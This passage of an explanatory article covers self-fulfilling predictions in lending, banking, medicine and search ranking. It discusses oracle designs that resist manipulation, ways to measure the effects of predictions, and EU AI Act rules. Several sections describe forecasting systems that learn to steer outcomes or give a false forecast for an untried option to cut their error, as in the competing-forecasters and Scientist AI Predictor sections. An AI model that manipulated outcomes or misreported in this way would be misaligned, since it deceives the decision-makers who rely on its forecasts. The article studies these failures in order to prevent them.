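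This method could work well in the bank example. If depositors stay calm when they see no forecast, the oracle learns from the hidden cases to forecast 30%, which is also correct when people read it. In the loan example, the method produces a wrong forecast. Suppose the lender charges everyone the lowest rate when it has no forecast, so that 5% default. The oracle learns to forecast 5%, which is correct while the forecast is hidden, but 7.5% default when the lender acts on it.

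The method also produces training data slowly. A lender that hides one forecast in a hundred would need 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 training cases, and would have to decide on those 1,000 loans without the oracle's help. People may be unwilling to go without a forecast on rare and important questions.

People may also get a hidden answer another way. A regulator who can't see an oracle's forecast about a bank might ask again in different words. If the second answer causes a run on the bank, the oracle has influenced the outcome used to score the first.

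Two oracles can cause the same problem for each other. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast on the assumption that nobody will see it but people will see the other's. The two oracles can then settle only on self-fulfilling forecasts, even though each company has followed the rule. To avoid this, the companies would have to hide both forecasts at once, along with any others that might influence prices.

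### Competing forecasters

Another approach is to forecast separately what would happen after each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. In their simplified model, no single forecast is correct, but forecasts of "many cases without distancing" and "few cases with distancing" can both be correct. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing.

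The forecaster can still influence which response people choose. Suppose a company is considering two projects with true chances of success of 50% and 25%, and will choose the one with the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses the first project, and the forecast's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first project a 20% chance, the company chooses the second, and the expected error falls to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the lie, because the company never tries the first project.

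Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule solves this problem. One alternative is to reward the forecaster mostly for how well the chosen action turns out, with a smaller reward for accuracy. But then somebody has to put a value on every outcome, and oracles were supposed to make that unnecessary.

Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each for how much more accurate it is than the others. With two forecasters, any increase in one's reward reduces the other's by the same amount. Making the world more predictable improves both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither earns a larger reward by doing it.

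In the project example, suppose both forecasters falsely give the first project a 20% chance. The company chooses the second project, both forecasts for it are correct, and both forecasters score zero. If one of them instead honestly reports 50% for the first project, and the company goes by the more favorable forecast for each project, it chooses the first. The honest forecaster's expected error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.09. The shared lie therefore can't last if each forecaster tries to improve its score given what the other reports.

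Hudson proves that this zero-sum competition produces honest forecasts for the best action, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum competition can do so. In the simulated world, competition prevented the network from learning to steer, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. One version, in which the network competed against a slightly different copy of itself, reduced steering faster than training that ignored the forecasts' effects.

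The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one has information that another lacks, the guarantee may sometimes fail, and Hudson leaves this for future work. If copies of one model always give identical answers, they tie whether or not those answers are honest, so competition between them helps only if training treats their answers as separate.

The company must also list its options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about their dishes, so a forecast that she won't enjoy her lunch could still lead her to order something cheap. A search that repeatedly halves the list can handle a very large number of options, but only if somebody has described them. The basic method also doesn't strictly reward honesty about actions that nobody takes, so forecasts about those actions may remain unreliable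 unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

The newest proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), turns the objection about training methods into a design rule. It describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger the design is meant to avoid with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup. If he has to predict the result, he can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

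The rule forbids training that rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its forecasts. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on how accurate each version's forecasts were after release. They may record later outcomes as ordinary observations for a future training run, but may not use them to favor a Predictor that caused them.

The data also separate established facts from what people say. For example, a newspaper's claim that a bank is insolvent is recorded only as something the newspaper said, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This should keep the Predictor from simply imitating people, including those who say things to get what they want.

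The Predictor can still forecast its own effects if someone asks. In the bank example, it would estimate a 30% risk of failure if the system publishes "30%" and a 95% risk if it publishes "95%". Separate software then chooses between these two correct forecasts using criteria that people have written and can check.

Another check, a guardrail, compares the risk of harm from publishing a forecast with the risk from giving no answer. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. If the bank's risk of failure is 30% without a forecast, publishing "95%" raises the log-odds from about −0.85 to 2.94. A guardrail that allows an increase of at most 1 would block that forecast.

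The safety argument concerns whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues reason that serious hidden harm would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, in the Predictor's estimates of risk. Few possible Predictors would make such errors, and training has no direct reason to favor those that do. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most

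C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training error, before training has favored any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented. The argument depends on C and R being small, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they provide only requirements for separating facts from claims, not a finished method.

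The bound also doesn't cover the simplest bank run. A 95% forecast of a run is not an error if the run happens, so even a perfectly honest Predictor could supply it. Protection would have to come from the software that chooses between forecasts and from the guardrail, which works only if its designers counted a bank run as a harm. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors either. LawZero, which is developing the design, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

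The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory. They also worry that it may arrive too late, because the leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Developers of ordinary forecasting models could adopt part of it sooner by training only on outcomes that their forecasts couldn't have influenced and by not using live results to choose between models. They would lose some of their most recent data, and a competitor that kept using live results might appear more accurate.

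## How to detect and measure a prediction's effect

To train a model only on outcomes that its forecasts couldn't have influenced, a developer has to know which outcomes they do influence. Good accuracy after release doesn't show this. Suppose two lenders each forecast a 10% default rate, and 10% of their borrowers default. The first lender's borrowers respond as in the earlier loan example, R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, so half of their defaults come from the interest it charges. The second lender's borrowers would default at a rate of 10% whatever it forecast. The two lenders' records look the same, and adding more borrowers would only make the 10% estimate more precise. Changing the forecast would reveal the difference. If both lenders announced 6% and set their interest rates to match, the first lender's default rate would fall to 8%, while the second's would stay at 10%.

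Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that ordinary data are enough to check whether a model is stable, but not whether it is optimal. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, checking optimality would also require knowing how every other possible model would have performed in use. An audit of accuracy alone is in effect a check for stability, and both forecasts in the redlining example, 20% and 8%, would pass.

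A loss of accuracy is more informative. If a calibrated model loses its calibration as soon as people start using it, as the cancer center's survival forecasts did, its predictions may have changed the outcomes. But a recession or a new mix of patients could also cause this, and refitting the model removes the evidence.

To measure a prediction's effect, an auditor needs cases where predictions differed for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The most reliable way to get them is to assign predictions at random. Comparing people who got high predictions with people who got low ones doesn't isolate the effect. A good credit model predicts higher risk for people who would default more often anyway, so the two groups would differ even if nobody read the forecasts.

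### Random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a randomized test of whether predictions affect yes-or-no outcomes. A lender, for example, would ignore its model for a while and label each applicant "high risk" or "low risk" by coin toss. It would treat applicants according to their labels, wait, and count the defaults in each group. Because chance decided the labels, the two groups would be alike at the start. If their default rates then differed by more than chance can explain, the labels caused the difference.

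The test needs enough people to tell a real difference from luck. Let a and b be the default rates that the two labels produce. The number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

Suppose the rates are 20% and 23%. Then a + b is 0.43, the top of the fraction is 0.86 − 0.1849 = 0.6751, and the bottom is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. The formula gives about 1,440 people per group.

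Gower-Winter and Krempl derive it from the chi-squared test, a standard way to compare two groups. For a sample that matches the true rates exactly, the test statistic is 2N(a − b)² / [2(a + b) − (a + b)²]. They set this equal to 3.841, a value the statistic would exceed in only 5% of tests if the labels had no effect.

They call the result the estimated minimum needed to detect an effect, but it gives only about a 50% chance of doing so. Because real samples don't match the true rates exactly, the observed difference with 1,440 people per group will be smaller than three points about half the time, and the lender will miss the effect. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detection. To reach that, the lender replaces 3.841, which is 1.96², with (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, and needs about 2,940 people per group. The added 0.84 is the margin that puts 80% of samples above the detection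 threshold.

| Default rates under the two labels | People per group, about 50% chance of detection | People per group, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 144 | 294 |
| 20% and 23% | 1,440 | 2,940 |
| 20% and 21% | 12,500 | 25,600 |
| 20% and 20.5% | 49,600 | 101,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Rare outcomes also require larger groups. A rise from 1% to 1.15% is the same relative increase as a rise from 20% to 23%, but the formula gives about 36,000 people per group instead of 1,440.

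Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the available cases. A hospital with 300 suitable patients a year would need almost 20 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. It could pool its data with other hospitals, but nobody can pool data for a forecast about whether one particular bank will fail. The problem is smaller for online platforms, because a company with enough users for a tiny effect to matter usually also has enough users to detect it.

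A test that finds no difference may still have missed a real effect, and the confidence interval shows how large that effect could be. If the lender tests 1,440 people per group and 20% default in both, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points, so the label could still be causing two extra defaults per hundred people.

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study such effects, so they reused one from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website. The site had placed some recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. The researchers treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no sign of this in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

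Discarding most of the recommendations that nobody clicked on raised the share of tests that detected the effect from 5% to 23% in samples of 1,000. But a company can only discard these recommendations after collecting data on them, so this doesn't reduce the amount of data it has to collect.

A test with random labels can still mislead. The staff have to treat the labels as real, because a doctor who knows that a warning is random will ignore it, and the test will show no effect. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a high-risk label pushes some borrowers into default and scares just as many others into paying on time, the two groups' averages will be the same. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can therefore show that predictions have an effect but can't show that they have none. Splitting the sample by income or age may reveal opposite effects, but each group will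 be smaller.

Experiments are also harder when a decision about one person affects others. Suppose a lender randomly refuses half of the buyers on a street. The refusals lower prices for the whole street and raise defaults among the buyers who got loans, so comparing the two groups understates the damage. To measure redlining this way, the lender would have to randomize whole neighborhoods, and its sample size would be the number of neighborhoods, not borrowers. The results may also take years, because loans can take that long to go bad.

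### When random predictions would harm people

Nobody should tell doctors at random that a patient in intensive care will die, because the doctors might withdraw life support. For lenders, random predictions would mean random interest rates, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* notes that regulation currently prevents such an experiment.

One milder form of randomization is the trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, in which only some doctors see the predictions. It measures the effect of using the model, which is usually what the hospital needs to know. It is fair to patients as long as nobody knows yet whether the model helps.

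A lender can approve a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and see whether they repay. It can also compare how well this group and the applicants it still refused keep up with debts to other lenders. If the refused group falls behind more often, refusal itself is probably causing defaults. The risk is that approved applicants who can't afford the new loan end up worse off.

Another option is to add a small random amount to each prediction, which some organizations may already do to protect privacy. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show that such noise reveals the effects of any new model whose predictions stay within the range of the noise, but nothing beyond that range. In the redlining example, a lender that varied its forecast for a refused area between 18% and 22% would find no effect, because it refuses the area at all of those values. It would have to forecast less than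 15% to discover that the area's default rate depends on the lender's decision.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle to detect and testing is too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to use a model at all unless some other method works. That seems too strict as a general rule. Doctors' own forecasts also influence outcomes and are just as hard to test, so banning the model would not remove the problem. It would make more sense to consider what people do with the prediction, since an untested warning that leads to a check-up is much less worrying than one that ends treatment.

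### Accidental changes in a score

Sometimes a technical rule changes a person's score without any change in their risk. The 14-day rule for counting credit inquiries and the exchange rate movements in Peru both had this effect. Researchers can then compare people whose scores changed with similar people whose scores did not, almost as if the changes had been assigned at random.

This method works only if the change is unrelated to the person's risk and affects the outcome only through the prediction. The first assumption fails if people can choose which side of the rule they end up on, as careful loan shoppers might. The second fails if something else affects the same people's outcomes at the same time, as the pandemic did during the regulatory change of March 2020.

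An auditor can partly check these assumptions. The two groups should have had the same default rate before their scores diverged. There should also be no jump in defaults at a cutoff the rule doesn't use, such as between people whose inquiries were 10 and 11 days apart. Passing these checks makes the comparison more believable but doesn't prove it valid, because the groups could still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

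The auditor also can't choose the size of the change or whom it affects. An accidental five-point change in scores is poor evidence of what a 100-point fall would do.

### Cutoffs and boundaries

Many organizations turn a score into a label at a cutoff, as Wisconsin did with its dropout warnings. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff are nearly the same, but only those on one side get the high-risk label. If everything else changes gradually at the cutoff, a jump in outcomes there is probably due to the label.

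Comparing cases just on either side of a line isolates a prediction's effect only if nothing else differs between the two sides. That assumption fails if other rules use the same line. Lenders changed how closely they checked applicants at a credit score of 620, so a jump in defaults there can't show what the score itself does to borrowers. The assumption also fails if people can push themselves over the line, or if someone drew the line where a difference already existed. The latter is the main doubt about comparisons at HOLC's map boundaries. A cutoff that a formula applies to everyone provides better evidence than a line drawn by people who know the area.

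Cutoff studies also need a lot of data, because only people near the cutoff are useful for the comparison. Even with more than 200,000 pupils, the Wisconsin study couldn't show whether the high-risk label had any effect.

Without further assumptions, the result applies only to people near the cutoff. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that it extends to everyone if the label changes each person's outcome by the same amount and the other influences on the outcome vary smoothly. The assumption of an equal effect is often doubtful in practice. Tutoring might help a pupil with an even chance of graduating but do nothing for one who has already stopped coming to school.

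Digital platforms also create cutoffs whenever they rank items. Two videos may have nearly the same predicted appeal, but only one gets the top spot. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes using such jumps in how content is displayed to measure a platform's influence without its cooperation.

### Learning from past predictions

If there was no randomness, accident or cutoff, an analyst may still be able to estimate the effect of predictions from a record of old ones, but this usually requires further assumptions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show this for a method they call "predicting from predictions". The analyst trains a second model to forecast the outcome from a person's features and the prediction they received, then uses it to estimate what would happen if the prediction were different.

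Suppose each late payment on a borrower's record raises the risk of default by 2 percentage points, and each point of predicted risk adds half a point by raising the borrower's interest rate. The lender's model predicts 4 points of risk per late payment. The actual default rate then rises by 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points per late payment, just as predicted. But the records fit another explanation equally well, in which each late payment adds 4 points of risk and the prediction has no effect. Everyone with three late payments got a prediction of 12%, so the records don't show how often such borrowers would default with a prediction of 6%. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that this problem arises whenever the features completely determine the prediction, unless the analyst makes assumptions about how the effects work.

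One such assumption is that the lender's model is more complicated than reality. Suppose the model predicts 2x + x² points for a borrower with x late payments. Actual defaults are then 2x + 0.5 × (2x + x²) = 3x + 0.5x² points.

| Late payments | Predicted risk | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 13.5% |

If the analyst knows that each late payment itself adds the same amount of risk, the curve in the default rates must come from the predictions. The default rates curve half as much as the predictions do, so each point of predicted risk must add half a point to the default rate. This method is attractive because modern machine learning models are often more complicated than what they predict. But if each late payment actually adds more risk than the last, the analyst will wrongly attribute the resulting curve to the predictions,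 and can't detect the mistake from the same records.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tried the method on American census data with simulated effects of predictions added. When one of their conditions held (random predictions, an overcomplicated model or predictions in the form of labels), the second model stayed accurate after a different model replaced the original one. When none held, using the old predictions made the second model less accurate. Because the researchers simulated the effects, the experiment can't show how often these conditions hold in lending or medicine.

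They also calculate the error that comes from ignoring the effect. If raising a prediction by one point raises the outcome by half a point, and a new model's predictions differ from the old ones by 10 points, forecasts based on the old data will be off by about 5 points. Doubling the difference between the models quadruples the squared error. They advise changing a model in small steps and checking the results each time. Even this requires a company to store the prediction each person received, and many datasets don't include it.

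### Uncertainty after repeated retraining

Retraining makes a model's estimates less certain than standard methods suggest. Suppose the lender in the loan example samples borrowers and by chance estimates a default rate of 11% when the true rate is 10%. It forecasts 11%, charges more, and the true rate becomes 10.5%. The next estimate has its own random error on top of the half point that the first error added to the true rate.

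*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much uncertainty accumulates this way. In the loan example, half of each error carries over into the next round, so the variance of the estimate eventually becomes a third larger than the latest sample alone would suggest. An interval meant to contain the stable forecast 95% of the time then contains it about 91% of the time. If nine tenths of each error carried over, that would fall to about 61%. More rounds of retraining don't fix this, because each round adds new errors.

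Gao and colleagues show how to calculate wider intervals that account for the inherited errors. They tested the method on simulated data, on a simulation based on a study of American pupils, and on a system that chooses between language models and learns from the answers it collects. The method requires knowing how strongly the model affects the data, which they estimate by deliberately making small changes to the model. An organization that never varies its model can't make this estimate. The intervals describe the stable forecast, which may be harmful.

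### How much power a platform has

To measure a firm's performative power over people's behavior, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner compare its current algorithm, a₀, with a set A of alternatives:

PP = the largest value, over all a in A, of the average of E|z(a₀) − z(a)|.

Here z is the outcome for one person or one search, such as 1 for a click on a given result and 0 for no click. E is the expected value, and the average is over everyone affected. The measure counts changes in either direction. If a new layout led 30 of 100 people to start clicking on a result and 30 others to stop, the total number of clicks would stay the same, but the power would be 0.6. An experiment normally compares group averages, in which opposite changes cancel out, so it can only establish a lower limit on the power.

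In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power. A firm has less power when users can turn to competitors or other alternatives, and more when it can treat each user differently. A firm with little power does best by learning what people already want, while a powerful firm can also gain by steering them. A small lender in the 1930s had less power than the FHA, even if both made the same forecast about the same street.

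*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the power of online search to influence what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results before they saw them, for example by swapping the first and second. Over five months, the researchers collected data on about 57,000 searches.

When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, that result got 42% fewer clicks. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed ads or shopping boxes, a lower rank and these elements together cut the first result's clicks by 66%. The effect of rank was even larger on Bing, but that estimate is less certain because the participants rarely used Bing. If a first result normally got clicks in half of all searches, a 42% loss would reduce that share to 29%, and Google's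 power over that result would be at least 0.21.

The researchers chose these rearrangements because of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own price comparison service. Google moved rival services down in its results, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The experiment makes it very plausible that such changes diverted a lot of traffic, but its 80 volunteers may not search the way most people do. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions. If the top results stayed bad for months, people might learn to look further down, or the demoted services might lose so much income that they got worse.

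A search ranking is a prediction about what the user wants. If clicks were used to judge the ranking, it would look accurate, even though in the experiment more than 40% of the clicks on the first result depended on it being ranked first rather than second.

### Deciding whether an effect is harmful

A self-fulfilling prediction can be beneficial, as when a teacher's high expectations help a pupil do better, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect. A self-defeating prediction can be harmful, as when a better credit score leads someone to borrow more than they can repay. Performative power would be the same for a change that helped everyone and one that harmed everyone, so it doesn't show whether a prediction's effect is good or bad.

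To judge a forecast, an auditor has to compare what happens under it with what would happen otherwise. The auditor should consider at least two alternatives: another forecast that would also come true, and no forecast at all. The redlining example had two correct forecasts. Suppose that without any forecast the lender would accept buyers from every area but ask for a larger down payment, and that the area has 100 would-be buyers a year. The figures for new loans and for the last row are invented.

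| Forecast for the area | Lender's response | Default rate | New mortgages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuses everyone | 20% | 0 |
| 8% | Lends on ordinary terms | 8% | 100 |
| None | Asks for a larger down payment | 6% | 60 |

The 20% forecast is the worst by both measures, although it is exactly right. The choice between the other two depends on whether giving 40 more families a mortgage justifies a slightly higher default rate. A statistical test can't settle that, but the comparison shows the tradeoff.

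The auditor should describe the "no forecast" case carefully, because people rarely act without any expectations. A hospital that switches off its model goes back to its doctors' judgment, which can also be self-fulfilling. The auditor should also count outcomes that the model doesn't predict, such as side effects or missed payments to other lenders, and check who bears them.

An auditor could work through the following steps:

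1. Find out who sees the forecast and what they do differently because of it.
2. Make sure the organization stores every prediction, the version of the model that made it, and the action that followed, including refusals.
3. List the outcomes nobody observes, such as repayment by rejected applicants, and look for another way to learn about them.
4. Look for predictions that differed by chance, by accident or at a cutoff. If there are none, ask for a small random test in which nobody gets worse treatment than usual.
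5. Before the test, decide how small an effect would matter and calculate how many people it takes to have an 80% chance of finding it.
6. Report the range of effects that fit the data, even if the result is not statistically significant.
7. Compare outcomes under the forecast, under another forecast that would come true, and under none.
8. Repeat the work when the organization refits the model or changes a threshold, because either can change how people respond.

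### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main rule on feedback loops applies only to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Article 15 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires developers to prevent "possibly biased outputs" from shaping the system's later inputs, or at least minimize that risk, and to deal with any loops that remain.

A bank that refits its credit model by hand once a year may fall outside this rule, since the model doesn't learn while in use. The word "biased" could also exclude some harmful loops. In the loan example, the lender's 10% forecast is correct and treats everyone the same, yet it causes half of the defaults.

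The other requirements in Article 15 could even favor a self-fulfilling model. High-risk systems must perform consistently, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. A model that causes some of the defaults it predicts can score well on both consistency and accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as one cause of data changes that can affect a model's output after release. That covers loops that make a model visibly worse, but an auditor who waits for performance to drop will miss loops that make it look better.

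Developers must also look for bias in their data. One of the EU AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, warns about biases that lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The recital, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that historical data can already contain such biases.

The EU AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define the category as systems meant "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". *Recital 58* explains that these systems are high-risk because they determine people's access to money and essential services. Before using one, a bank must assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment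 for high-risk AI systems*. This assessment would be a natural place to consider whether refusals cause defaults, but the bank does it before it has any data on the system's effects.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same list. The amendments also allow banks and other users of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. That would let a bank check whether its forecasts affect some groups more than others.

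The new rules cover systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Routine refitting on new data may not count as such a change, so an older credit model could keep learning from the defaults it helped cause without being covered. High-risk systems meant for public authorities, such as those that decide who is eligible for benefits, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.
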